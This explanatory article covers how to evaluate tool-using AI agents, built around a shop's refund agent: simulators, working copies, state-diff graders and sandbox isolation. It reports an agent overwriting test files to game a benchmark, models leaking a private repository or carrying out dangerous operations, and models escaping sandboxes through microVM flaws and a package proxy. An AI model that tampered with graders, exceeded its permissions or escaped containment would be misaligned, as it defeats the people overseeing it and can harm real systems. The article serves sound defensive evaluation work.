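Zhang got much better results with a more lenient test. It covered 110 scenarios with 14 services and compared only the values that a calling program would receive, allowing for differences in timestamps and identifiers. With the service's source code in the prompt, the simulator matched the real service in 93 percent of scenarios. The scenarios averaged fewer than two calls, so errors in the hidden data had little chance to affect later responses. Those errors would have more chances to do so if an agent made 20 calls.

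The shop doesn't have its payment company's source code, and Zhang found that the match fell to 18 percent without such code. Stronger models fixed only 11 of 90 failures, while adding one example reply for each type of request raised the match to 40 percent. A team with a poor simulator should therefore collect real replies before paying for a better model.

Record and replay matched in none of Zhang's scenarios. This result generalizes less than it seems to, because many scenarios deliberately tested situations missing from the recordings, and the recordings for two of the three systems contained no reply text. A more advanced method that adapts recorded replies still matched only 7 percent when Zhang gave it real replies.

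Williams and colleagues gave their simulator much more to work with. They studied about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used the coding agent Codex, and had a model imitate the tools as a new agent continued each session. The simulator could consult four things:

- the original session, including its tool errors
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands
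- a database of past tool calls and replies
- read-only access to network services

With all four, another model mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5 percent of the time, up from 11.6 percent without them. That measures how convincing the simulation was, but it is more useful to know that GPT-5.4 misbehaved at similar rates in simulated and real sessions. By this point the simulator was only partly an imitation, because it could run many commands for real.

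The best evidence about customer service comes from Nubank, a bank whose agents handle questions about card deliveries. Alcobaça and colleagues tested four versions of one agent with simulated customers and simulated tools, then compared the scores with those from real conversations. The simulated scores ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.74, but with only four versions, chance alone would produce one at least that strong about 13 percent of the time. Scores from a simpler simulator, which had no detailed plan for each conversation, ranked the best version last. Some of the researchers work for Guardrails AI, which makes the more elaborate simulator.

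Many recent simulators are used more for training than for testing. Reinforcement learning trains a model through rewards, and *CM2* (2026) calls simulation by language models the dominant way to extend it to tool use. *GTM* (2025) gives as reasons that calls to real services are slow and that many cost money. But an agent can learn a simulator's mistakes. If a simulated payment service never times out, the agent gets no practice in checking whether a slow refund went through. Training on a simulator can still improve performance with real tools. A small model that Lu and colleagues trained on their simulator improved from 40 to 60 percent on file tasks in a separate benchmark with real tool servers, but only from 9.5 to 13.3 percent on the harder database tasks.

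### One refund, two opposite errors

Suppose a customer bought only the lamp, for $38. The agent requests a $38 refund, gets a slow reply, and sends the request again. The real service would refuse the second request because nothing is left to refund. But the simulator fails to account for the first refund and replies "succeeded". The test then records that the agent refunded $76 on a $38 purchase, which the real service would not have allowed.

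Suppose the lamp was part of the $90 order. The agent again requests $38 twice. The real service would accept both requests, because $52 would remain after the first, and the shop would lose $38. This time the simulator rejects the second request as a duplicate, and the test records one correct refund.

| | Lamp bought alone for $38 | Lamp in a $90 order |
|---|---|---|
| Real service, second request | Refuses | Pays another $38 |
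| Simulator, second request | Pays another $38 | Refuses |
| Loss in the test | $38 | None |
| Loss in production | None | $38 |
| Type of error | False alarm | Missed harm |

Language models do invent refusals like this. Liu and colleagues describe a call that marked a task as completed. DeepSeek-V3.2 replied that the task was already completed, although the prompt stated that it was still in progress. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected the same call because of an unmet dependency that didn't exist. In another case, four models rejected valid wildlife records, and three of the models did so because of supposedly invalid latitudes. Many real services have rules like these, so a person reading the transcript could easily miss the mistake.

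In both orders, the agent repeated a refund request without checking whether the first had gone through. The false alarm therefore revealed a real weakness, even though the recorded loss could not have happened. A team should grade the agent's action separately from the loss. A rule that flags any repeated refund request without a status check in between would catch both cases, whatever the simulator returned.

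False alarms are easier to find than missed harms, because people usually review the runs that a test flags and ignore the rest. To estimate how many harms a test missed, testers have to check a sample of the runs that passed. Suppose 900 runs passed, and a reviewer checks 100 of them at random and finds nothing. Up to about 25 missed harms could remain among the 900, at 95 percent confidence. The reviewer also needs to know what the real service would have replied, which the transcript doesn't show.

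### What imitation can and cannot show

Imitation works well for rare and dangerous situations, because the developer can choose the tool's reply and nobody gets hurt. The shop can make the imitated payment service time out after paying, or put a fraudster's hidden instructions in a customer's email. In one of Jia and colleagues' scenarios, an agent closed a building permit while a fire-safety reinspection was still pending, an experiment no city would allow on its real permits.

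Imitating tools also allows far more runs. Jia and colleagues had people write seven scenarios for each of 16 types of risk, and a language model expanded these to 1,072. They ran 25,728 tests on 12 models. Zhang's simulator took about 1.5 to 3 seconds per call, so the 20 calls in a refund case would take 30 to 60 seconds. Mocks and recordings respond in under a millisecond.

Simulation was useful for early screening at Nubank, where Alcobaça and colleagues tried 29 configurations of an agent in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. They found broken tool calls and a server that couldn't interpret tool calls at all. In the simulation, the candidate they chose failed to look up the status of a card 35.2 percent of the time, compared with 2.4 percent for the existing model. They improved its instructions before trying it on real customers. In the live test, the share of customers who finished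 without asking for a person rose by 8.8 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction. The team did not run a live test of candidates chosen without simulation, so it is unknown how much the simulation contributed.

Alcobaça and colleagues also note that their simulation does not test how the bank's own systems behave, how long they take, what data they keep or what side effects they cause. For the shop, such a simulation would not show whether two refund requests sent a second apart both go through. A mock returns whatever answer its programmer chose, a recording contains an answer only if someone once tried it, and a language model's answer is a guess. To find out, the shop needs a working service, such as the payment company's practice account.

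## Working copies of real applications

A working copy runs separately from production and keeps its own data. If the shop's agent requests the same $38 refund twice, code in the copy checks the stored balance each time, so nobody has to script or guess the second reply.

The shop needs copies of its order system, its email service and its payment service. It owns the order system and can install a second copy on another machine. It doesn't own the email or payment software, so for each it has to find a substitute, write one, or use whatever the vendor offers.

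### Finding or writing a substitute

Email is relatively easy to copy because open-source mail servers exist. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces Toolathlon, a benchmark that uses the mail server Poste.io in place of Gmail and the shop software WooCommerce in place of Shopify. The paper explains that a realistic Gmail inbox would need hundreds of Google accounts to send the messages, and that someone would have to reset it before every run. An open-source substitute is complete software with real permissions and error messages, but it is a different product, so an agent that handles returns well in WooCommerce may still make mistakes under Shopify's rules.

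The alternative is to write a functional clone. In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) cloned parts of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar using only public documentation. They made a database table for each type of object, such as a message or a channel. For each kind of request, they wrote code that checks the request, changes the tables and returns a reply in the documented format. Other software redirects the agent's requests, so a command addressed to Slack reaches the clone instead.

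They also define when a clone is good enough. Treat the real service as a function f that takes a request r and the stored data S, and gives new data and a reply. A clone g is equivalent if

g(r, S) = f(r, S) for every S and every r in R*

where R* is the set of requests that the test tasks use. Limiting the comparison to R* makes the job feasible, since the benchmark covers 108 kinds of request. The trouble is that the agent chooses the requests. If it finds a sensible route that the developers didn't foresee, it leaves R* and may get an error that production would not give.

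Pysklo and colleagues also ignore notifications when grading. That suits their tasks but not the shop's, because a notification about a refund may reach a customer.

### A payment company's test mode

For payments, the shop would normally use the vendor's test mode. Stripe issues separate access keys for testing and live use, and a request with a test key acts only on test data. Stripe's code checks the balance, so a third $38 refund on the $90 charge fails as it would in production. Special card numbers trigger particular outcomes, and one makes a refund first show as succeeded and later change to failed. The shop can use that card to test whether its agent promises customers refunds that later fail.

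No card network or bank takes part in a test mode, so disputes, delays and failures happen only when the developer triggers them, and the developer can't learn from it how often they happen to real customers. Stripe also doesn't automatically email receipts for test payments, so the shop won't notice that some customers would get both a receipt and the agent's message.

The shop can't take a snapshot of Stripe's database or roll it back, but it can create a new customer and a new $90 charge for every run, then list the refunds on that charge afterwards. The order database has to hold the new charge's identifier, or the agent's lookup at call 11 will fail. Each run also needs a new email address. Otherwise, an agent that searches by email in the fiftieth run will find fifty customers who each bought a lamp.

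### Data, accounts and permissions

An empty application makes a poor test. Li, Zhao and colleagues point out that a file is easier to find when it is alone in a folder than when it is one of ten, even if the instructions are almost identical. About two thirds of Toolathlon's tasks start with prepared data, such as a university course with dozens of students.

Synthetic records also have to be consistent with each other. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, present Thinkingbox, a set of 507 business tasks that includes retail refunds. They started from confidential support cases and replaced every person, company and record with an invented one, but kept the connections, so an order is still linked to its customer, delivery history, payments and any earlier support ticket. These connections also affect grading, because an agent that always opens a new ticket will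 create a duplicate when one already exists, and fail.

The agent's account should have the same permissions as in production, and the grader and the reset program should run under accounts that the agent can't use. Otherwise, the agent may be able to tamper with the grading. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that in SWE-Lancer, a coding benchmark, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100 percent without doing any of the work. *CoMemBench* (2026), which uses 25 MCP servers, keeps set-up, data export, grading and cleanup away from the agent, and starts only the servers allowed at each stage.

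### The clock and arriving events

Suppose the shop allows refunds for 30 days after delivery, and a developer writes a test in which the lamp arrived 20 days ago. If the copy follows the real calendar, the correct answer changes from a refund to a refusal within two weeks, even though nobody has changed the test. Thinkingbox avoids this by giving each task a fixed date.

In some environments, time passes during the task. The simulated clock in *Gaia2* (2026) runs while the model generates text, so the environment may change before a slow agent acts. *ARE* (2025) describes the underlying platform, which can also insert random events, such as new emails or new products for sale, by default ten a minute. These events mostly test whether the agent can ignore distractions, since they don't change the correct solution.

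The shop would learn more from an event that changes the correct action, such as an employee issuing a manual refund between the agent's calls 15 and 16. The developer should trigger this event after the agent's 15th call rather than after a set time. If the refund always happens after 40 seconds, fast and slow agents will take different tests, because a fast agent will have finished by then and a slow one will see the refund in time.

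### Snapshot, run and reset

Agent-Diff handles each run in five steps:

1. It creates a fresh set of empty database tables.
2. It fills them from a template, so every run starts with the same data.
3. It saves a snapshot of the tables and lets the agent work.
4. It saves a second snapshot and compares the two.
5. It deletes the tables.

Each run has its own tables, which lets many runs happen at once without affecting each other. Toolathlon puts each task in a separate container, a package that holds an application and everything it needs to run. It finishes all 108 tasks in about 70 minutes with ten running in parallel.

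An incomplete reset can make an agent look better than it is. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026), a study of web agents, found six successes that came from changes earlier runs had left on the test site. Removing those successes reversed one of the study's verdicts. In the shop example, the agent might refund the lamp in the first run and do nothing in the second. If the reset left the refund in place, a grader that only checks for a $38 refund would pass both runs.

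A reset therefore has to cover everything a later run could read, including sent mail, cached replies, files on the agent's machine and any notes the agent keeps between cases. One easy check uses a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the data. CoMemBench records a digest at the start and end of each run. If two runs of the same task start with different digests, the reset has failed.

Some benchmarks avoid resets because they are hard to do. *MCP-AgentBench* (2025) left out every server that keeps data between requests. *DynamicMCPBench* covers 121 live servers, but only 12 percent of its tasks change anything, and those need sandboxes and are harder to reproduce. Its strongest agents solve about half of all its tasks. Such results are weak evidence of how well an agent would handle refunds, because the shop's most expensive mistakes happen in calls that change something.

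### A grader for the refund

The grader below compares two snapshots of the shop's data. It looks for the intended refund and fails the run if anything else has changed. Amounts are in cents.

```python
def diff(before, after):
    changes = []
    for table in before:
        for key in before[table].keys() | after[table].keys():
            old = before[table].get(key)
            new = after[table].get(key)
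            if old != new:
                changes.append((table, key, old, new))
    return changes

def grade(before, after):
    customer = "maria@example.com"
    refunds = balances = 0
    for table, key, old, new in diff(before, after):
        added = old is None
        if (table == "refunds" and added
                and new["charge"] == "ch_lamp"
                and new["amount"] == 3800):
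            refunds += 1
        elif (table == "charges" and key == "ch_lamp"
                and new == {**old, "refunded": 3800}):
            balances += 1
        elif (table == "emails" and added
                and customer in (new["from"], new["to"])):
            pass              # mail to or from this customer is fine
        else:
            return False      # any other change fails the run
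    return refunds == 1 and balances == 1
```

Pysklo and colleagues apply the same rule in Agent-Diff, where a run fails if it makes any change the task doesn't require. They exempt fields that change by themselves, such as the time of the last update, and a full version of the shop's grader would need the same exemption.

| What the agent does | Grader's result | Right result |
|---|---|---|
| Gets a yes, refunds $38 once | Pass | Pass |
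| Refunds $38 twice | Fail | Fail |
| Leaves out the amount and refunds $90 | Fail | Fail |
| Promises a refund but never requests it | Fail | Fail |
| Refunds $38 and also changes the delivery address | Fail | Fail |
| Refunds $38 before asking the customer | **Pass** | Fail |
| Refunds $38 but tells the customer it was $90 | **Pass** | Fail |
| Reads ten other customers' records on the way | **Pass** | Fail |

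The stored data is still correct after the last three mistakes. To catch them, the shop has to compare the times of the emails and the refund, check what the emails say, and search the log of calls for records the agent had no reason to open. Thinkingbox can miss similar mistakes. In 477 of its 507 tasks, the verdict depends only on stored data and side effects, so a run can pass even if the agent misinforms the user. The other 30 tasks also use a language model to check the final message.

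A grader also can't detect changes that the copy doesn't store. When the reason given for a refund is "fraudulent", Stripe also adds the customer's card and email to its block lists. If the agent gave that reason in a clone without block lists, the clone would show only an ordinary refund, and the run would pass.

Even with these gaps, checking the data is far better than checking whether the agent seems to have finished. Li, Ko and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models. In 81 percent of them, the agent made at least one call that changes data and then ended normally, with a closing message and no open question. The database comparison showed extra changes in 43 percent of the failures and missing changes in 25 percent.

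### How often graders are wrong

WebArena (2023), the best-known early benchmark built on working copies, has self-hosted versions of a shop, a discussion forum, GitLab and other sites. Its grading has needed many repairs. *WebChoreArena* (2025) reports that 75 WebArena tasks have annotation errors and 59 have evaluation problems, enough to cap scores at around 80 percent. A separate manual review for *Surfer 2* (2025) corrected the labels of 71 tasks.

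*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) checked 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. It judged 15.3 percent of those verdicts wrong because the agent had succeeded or the task was impossible.

| Benchmark | What its grader checks | Wrong failures |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Text of the answer, web address, page contents | 5 of 23 |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus images | 3 of 23 |
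| OSWorld | Final state of a virtual computer | 10 of 57 |
| AssistantBench | Answer to a question about the open web | 5 of 23 |
| WorkArena | Records and fields in business software | 0 of 24 |

WorkArena's result suggests that checking structured records is more reliable than matching text. In one WebArena run, for instance, the agent correctly listed five book recommendations and was still marked as failing. But the samples are small. If 10 percent of WorkArena's failure verdicts were wrong, a sample of 24 would have about an 8 percent chance of including no wrong verdicts. OSWorld also checks final state, and its graders rejected eight valid solutions that their programmers hadn't expected.

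Dong and colleagues looked only at failures, so their figures leave out runs that passed but should have failed. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* reports one such run in WebArena. The agent had to find the total time of a walk followed by a drive, and the right answer was 63 minutes. It gave two times that add up to 53 minutes, and the language model that grades such answers accepted them.

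According to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), a revised release called WebArena-Verified has audited tasks and answers, graders that always give the same verdict on the same run, and numbered versions of the data. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) sets out a sensible procedure for teams that correct verdicts by hand. Reviewers change a failure to a success only if there is evidence that the agent met the requirements, and they give the stored data more weight than the agent's own account. They then publish both the original and corrected scores.

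The shop can find many grading errors before it tests any agent. Thinkingbox's reviewers check that each grader rejects a run in which nothing happens. The shop could do the same, then complete the correct refund by hand in two or three different ways and check that the grader passes each one. If the shop's policy allows either a refund or store credit, the grader has to accept both. Thinkingbox leaves out tasks with more than one defensible outcome, which makes grading cleaner but the tasks less like real customer service.

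### What current environments show

Thinkingbox is the most useful for a business like the shop, because Li, Ko and colleagues ran every task 20 times with each model.

| Model | Average success | Tasks solved in all 20 runs | Tasks never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 of 507 | 106 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 of 507 | 147 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 68 of 507 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 have almost the same average but fail in different ways. GPT-6 Astra tends to succeed every time on a task or fail every time, while Kimi K3 can solve nearly every task but few of them reliably. The shop could handle GPT-6 Astra's failures by sending certain kinds of cases to an employee, but with Kimi K3 almost any case might go wrong. A single run per task would not reveal this difference.

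On the retail tasks, Kimi K3 averages 82.2 percent, Claude Opus 5 80.7 percent and GPT-6 Astra 71.7 percent. All of these figures come from tests with a cooperative simulated customer who has a fixed goal, so the models may score lower with real customers. Two model judges flagged 6.3 percent of the simulated customers' follow-up messages as containing unsupported facts, but among the messages that human reviewers checked, they agreed with the judges much less often on flagged messages than on those rated sound.

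Most failures in Thinkingbox included a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup that the agent didn't recover from. The share was 97 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 96 percent for Claude Opus 5. These figures are partly a result of the method, since any failed run with an unresolved error was counted in this category even if something else also went wrong. Still, an imitation that always returns "succeeded" would have hidden the problem.

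Safety benchmarks use similar copies to test whether agents do harm. OpenAgentSafety (Vijayvargiya et al.) has 356 tasks built around self-hosted applications for file sharing (OwnCloud), code hosting (GitLab) and issue tracking (Plane). It adapts these from TheAgentCompany, a 2024 benchmark set in a simulated software company. In one task, a fired employee asks the agent to make a private code repository public, and several models did so. In another, a customer talks the agent into a large unauthorized discount, a risk similar to the shop's.

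Vijayvargiya and colleagues had a language model judge each run and also checked the final state of the files and websites. In 6 to 15 percent of tasks, depending on the agent, the judge rated a run safe when the state check had found harm. The state check, in turn, counts an attempted leak as safe if the upload fails. The study's unsafe rates are out of date because its agents used models from 2024 and 2025, but the disagreement between the two methods still shows that a safety test needs both.

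*LITMUS* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to an operating system. In each of its 819 test cases, an agent on a Linux machine receives a request to do something dangerous, such as adding a login key for an outsider or stopping a security service. One model judges what the agent said, and another uses the output of inspection commands to judge what happened to the machine. The two sometimes disagree. In the worst cases, the agent refused in words after the operation had already gone through. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 40.6 percent of the high-risk operations.

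Zhang and colleagues say their rollback guarantees that cases don't affect each other, but that claim seems too strong. A language model undoes the changes listed for each case, trying another command if one fails, so unlisted changes can remain. Restoring the whole disk from a saved image would be slower but would also remove the unlisted changes.

| Environment | What it copies | Tasks | Best or typical result | Main limit |
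|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon (2025) | 32 applications, some live and some self-hosted | 108 | Best model in the original test solved 38.6% | Scores predate current models |
| Agent-Diff (2026) | Clones of four office services | 224 | Best of nine models passed 76% | Covers only part of each service |
| Thinkingbox (2026) | Business systems in five industries | 507 | Claude Opus 5 averages 66.5% | Small databases, cooperative users |
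| OpenAgentSafety (2025) | Files, code hosting, issue tracking | 356 | 49–73% unsafe | Models from 2024 and 2025 |
| LITMUS (2026) | A full Linux system | 819 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 40.6% of dangerous operations | Rollback may miss changes |

These percentages can't be compared across rows, since the tasks and the definitions of success differ. Rankings may not carry over from one benchmark to another either. When Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four safety benchmarks, they found no sign that the benchmarks ranked the models in a similar order. Some disagreement is natural because the four cover different kinds of risk, but it means the shop can't use a benchmark about something else to pick the safest model for refunds.

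### What the copies leave out

Most copies contain very little data. Thinkingbox's retail database has 86 rows in 22 tables, while a real shop's may have millions. In production, a search for a common name may return several pages, and an agent that reads only the first may miss the right account. Developers can fix the copy fairly easily by generating more records, as long as these include near-duplicates and not just many unrelated people.

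Services run by other companies are harder to copy. The lamp's delivery status comes from a courier and the refund goes through a bank, and either service can be slow, wrong or unavailable. The shop can write a stand-in for the courier, but it needs production data to know how often the stand-in should make mistakes.

Copies also tend to remove security checks. In Agent-Diff, software logs the agent in automatically, so the test can't show what the agent does when a session expires. In AssistantBench, which uses the live web, Dong and colleagues found five cases where an agent was wrongly marked as failing. All five came from broken tasks, which they attribute to problems such as dead search engines and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out. A team whose agent uses a browser should add some of these obstacles to its copy, along with limits on how many requests the agent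 can make per minute.

Finally, the original application keeps changing after it is copied. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) collected 9,273 past versions of 515 MCP servers, an average of 18 each. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) fixes the version of each of its 36 servers so that results stay comparable, but each update to a service makes the fixed version less like it.

A model may also lack information about recent changes to a service. Box introduced a new set of requests, called Hubs, in July 2025, after most of the models in Agent-Diff had been trained. Giving the models Box's documentation raised their scores by 19 points on tasks that involve Hubs and by about 3 points on other Box tasks. A test using a clone without Hubs would have missed the tasks on which the documentation helped most.

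### Detecting when a copy has drifted

Teams can look for drift by sending the same requests to the copy and the original and comparing the replies. Software engineers call this contract testing. Pysklo and colleagues ran contract tests for every kind of request in their clones, comparing field names, data types, error codes and the way long lists are split into pages. They also had a language model send invalid and extreme values to the real services to find undocumented errors.

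If the shop wrote its own clone of the payment service, it could run tests like these every night. Each row continues from the one before.

| Request | What both systems should do |
|---|---|
| Refund $38 of a new $90 charge | Accept; $52 left |
| Refund $38 again | Accept; $14 left |
| Refund $38 a third time | Refuse, with the same error code |
| Refund with no amount | Accept; refund the last $14 |
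| Refund a charge that doesn't exist | Refuse, with the same error code |

Comparing only the format of replies would miss some serious faults. A clone that accepts a second refund without reducing the balance still returns a reply with all the right fields. After each refund, the test should read the charge from both the clone and the real application and compare the amounts, ignoring identifiers and timestamps.

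These tests would naturally compare the clone with the vendor's test mode, where refunds cost nothing, but a match there doesn't prove that the clone matches the live service. The shop can safely compare some live behavior by sending requests that only read data. It can also check whether the clone has ever returned each error that the shop's existing refund software gets in production. If "charge under dispute" appears in the production log every week but has never appeared in a test, the shop should add that error to the clone next.

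When a contract test fails, the shop has to correct the copy and rerun the agent on every case that uses the affected request. It should also record which version of the copy produced each score. Otherwise, the shop can't tell whether a drop from 95 to 90 percent means that the agent got worse or that the copy got more accurate.

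## Keeping the effects of a test inside

A working copy protects the shop's real orders only if the agent has no route to them. A route may remain if the copied order system runs on the same company network as the live one, or if the refund tool still holds a live key. Isolation means closing these routes, so that nothing the agent does in a test changes or exposes anything outside the test.

Isolation applies mainly to tool calls, because the model itself usually runs on its developer's servers and only produces text. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, carries out a model's tool calls in a sandbox that limits the model's access to external systems, according to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*.

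### What isolation has to stop

| What needs protection | What could go wrong | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| The host machine | The agent's code reads the host's files or uses up its memory | A script finds a developer's saved passwords |
| The internal network | A tool connects to another company system | A test changes the live order database |
| The internet | A tool contacts outsiders | A real customer gets a test email |
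| Other test runs | One run changes what another sees | An agent finds a refund from the previous run |

These need separate controls. A sealed container with an open network connection protects the host but not the internet.

The controls also depend on how the agent acts. The shop's agent only makes function calls and never runs code, so it poses little risk to the host. The main dangers are that its refund or email tools are set up with the wrong address or key. If the shop gave the agent a shell to analyse spreadsheets of returns, the host would need much stronger protection.

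Small risks add up over many runs. If each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of affecting something outside the test environment, the chance that this happens at least once in 5,000 runs is about 39 percent. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the large number of runs as one reason cybersecurity tests need special care. Another reason is that these tests favour models that persist and find creative ways past obstacles.

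### Containers and virtual machines

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls memory, files and devices, which other programs access through system calls. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel the agent's code can reach. *From fork() to Fleet* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a talk by an engineer who works on OpenAI's agent infrastructure, compares the main types.

A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and the network, and caps its use of memory and processor time. All containers on a machine share one kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can expose the host and every other test on it. A filter can block system calls that the agent shouldn't need. But nobody can predict everything an open-ended agent will need, so a strict filter may block a legitimate tool.

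A user-space kernel, such as gVisor, is a program that handles most system calls itself, so few of them reach the host's kernel. An attacker would have to break through both kernels.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, and the processor's hardware keeps it apart from the host. Even an agent with full administrator rights inside the virtual machine doesn't control the host. The host still needs software to run the machine and imitate its disks and network cards, and that software can have flaws that could let the agent reach the host. A small virtual machine, or microVM, reduces this risk by imitating only a few devices.

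| Type | What it shares with the host | Cost | Effect on fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The kernel | Lowest; nearly full speed | Runs most Linux software, but strict filters can block tools |
| User-space kernel | A small part of the kernel, through an intermediary | Slower for programs that make many system calls | Programs that need an unsupported feature fail |
| Small virtual machine | Hardware and a small control program | Slower switches to the host; memory is harder to reclaim | A complete Linux system, though graphics processors are awkward to share |
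| Full virtual machine | Hardware and a larger control program | Usually the most memory and the slowest start | Widest choice of operating systems and devices |

Bhardwaj recommends starting with microVMs, because engineers can often fix a slow system but a breach can permanently damage trust. He also says teams often begin with something lighter and then find their agents need a complete Linux machine. This is good advice for agents that run code, but a container with strict network rules is probably enough for the shop's function-calling agent.

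Even microVMs can fail. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had teams of its strongest models attack its new training environment. Some escaped microVMs, and others passed signals between machines that should have been separate. OpenAI sent fixes to several open-source projects, including gVisor and the Linux kernel, and expects future models to find flaws it doesn't yet know about. Few teams could afford the hundreds of billions of tokens the exercise used, but any team can benefit by installing the fixes promptly.

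A team can keep test runs separate by giving each one a fresh disk. Bhardwaj describes a method called copy-on-write, in which a new disk shares its contents with a clean original and takes up extra space only for the parts that change. Deleting the disk after the run removes every change on it. The method covers only the disk, so the team should also restart the machine to clear its memory.

### Network rules

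The safest network rule blocks every connection except those to destinations on the team's allow list. A list of forbidden sites is much weaker, because nobody can name every site an agent shouldn't visit. Security Arsenal, a security vendor, recommends keeping numbered versions of the allow list and raising an alert whenever something tries to connect elsewhere. The version numbers let a team look up later which rules applied to a run.

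The shop's list could be short:

| Destination | What may connect | Allowed use |
|---|---|---|
| The model's API | The harness | Sending prompts and receiving replies |
| Copied order system | The order tools | Reading and updating test orders |
| Test mail server | The email tool | Sending and reading test messages |
| Stripe | The payment gateway | Looking up charges, making refunds and checking them |
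| Anything else | Nothing | Blocked, with an alert |

Checking a refund's destination against the list doesn't show whether the refund is practice or real, because Stripe receives both at the same internet address. The shop also has to check the access key.

The rules also have to cover DNS, the service that translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Constantin reports that in September 2026, a badly configured DNS server gave a model in training at OpenAI a way to reach the internet. The test's DNS server should translate only the names on the allow list.

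After an experiment with an agent in a restricted sandbox, AISI warned that an agent could put sensitive information even in its requests to services it is allowed to use. This is another reason for the shop to test with invented customers, even if it trusts every service on the list.

A single mistake shouldn't be enough to open a route out of the test environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes network controls designed so that breaking into one program isn't enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. A second control adds little if the same mistake can disable both. Suppose the shop's network rule and its payment key each have a 1 percent chance of being wrong. If the mistakes are independent, both will be wrong one time in 10,000, but if a single setting called "production" selects both, one typing error makes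 both wrong and the chance is back to 1 percent.

### Local copies of packages and websites

Blocking internet access also removes tools and information an agent would normally use. A coding agent may need to install packages, which are ready-made pieces of software, or look up how a service works. If it can't, it may fail a task that it would complete in production.

A mirror, or local copy, restores some of this realism. Documentation is a good thing to copy first because it takes up little space and can make a large difference, as Box's documentation did in the Agent-Diff tests. According to Constantin, OpenAI's most advanced models now browse and search a cached copy of the web during training.

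A caching proxy downloads a package when an agent first asks for it, so it connects to both the sandbox and the internet. A read-only mirror holds only packages that someone has already put there, so it needs no internet connection during the test. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that the agents in the OpenAI incident of July 2026 escaped through a flaw in a package proxy, and that the sandboxes themselves were not the problem. Jason Keirstead of LangGuard AI told the site that the agents hadn't needed the proxy. He would have made them ask a person or another agent to put each package in a read-only location.

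Keirstead's method is safer, but it is less realistic if the agent can install packages in seconds in production. A team could get most of the benefit by stocking the mirror with every package that earlier runs used. It could then record failed requests, add the missing packages between runs and repeat the affected tests.

The record of failed requests also shows how much the mirror affects the score. Suppose an agent solves 70 of 100 research tasks offline, and 15 of its 30 failures involve a page missing from the mirror. With those pages, it might have solved from 70 to 85. If that range is too wide for the team's decision, the team should add the pages and rerun the 15 tasks.

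A mirror also goes out of date, and a cached website can't process an order or reply to a message. To test those actions, the team needs a working copy of the service.

### Access keys outside the sandbox

An agent can't misuse or reveal a key it never has. Anthropic asks its testing partners to keep the keys for the model's API outside the test environment. The shop can do the same with its payment key by sending requests through a gateway, a small program that runs outside the sandbox and adds the key. In this simplified example, the gateway also checks that the key is a test key and that the agent is allowed to make the request.

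```python
ALLOWED = {("read", "charge"), ("read", "refund"),
           ("create", "refund")}

def gateway(action, item, details, run):
    if run.stopped:
        return {"error": "this run has ended"}
    if not run.key.startswith("sk_test_"):
        run.stop("the key is not a test key")
    elif (action, item) not in ALLOWED:
        run.stop("request outside scope")
    else:
        return send_to_stripe(action, item, details, run.key)
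    return {"error": "this run has ended"}
```

By design, the gateway doesn't correct the agent's mistakes. If the agent leaves out the amount and refunds the whole $90, the request goes through to Stripe's test mode, and the grader fails the run. A gateway that blocked the request would hide a mistake that might cost real money later. If the production system blocks refunds without an amount, the test should include that rule.

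If a tool needs a key inside the sandbox, the team should issue one that works only for the test, expires soon after the run and can be cancelled at any time. If this key leaks after a 15-minute run, it will soon be useless, whereas a permanent key would stay dangerous until someone noticed the leak.

### Checking the seal and the task

After tests at several organisations reached real systems in the summer of 2026, Anthropic reviewed its practices. It concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now follows a set of practices that it also asks of every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards.

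By default, these tests run in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model's API. Partners verify this before every evaluation. Frequent checks are worthwhile because configuration mistakes are common. When Anthropic searched recent transcripts from its own tests, it found several sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, but none had led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

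The shop's check should run from inside the sandbox and include connections that ought to work. If it only confirmed that outside connections fail, it would also pass when the network was down or the checking program was broken.

| Attempt from inside the sandbox | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Connect to an outside server that the shop owns | Blocked, with an alert |
| Look up an internet name that isn't on the list | No answer |
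| Connect to the live order system | Blocked, with an alert |
| Open a test order in the copied system | Works |
| Send a message through the test mail server | Arrives there and goes no further |

Anthropic also asks partners to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox before testing begins. The model first examines the configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, the model has no internet access, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first. This makes sense for a model with strong hacking skills and fewer safeguards, but it would be excessive for the shop's refund agent.

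Partners also have to confirm that each task can be solved. According to Anthropic, an agent given an impossible task often looks for another way to finish it, which makes the agent more likely to go outside its scope. GitLab (2026) gives a similar explanation for the OpenAI incident, in which the agent was stuck on its task before it attacked the proxy.

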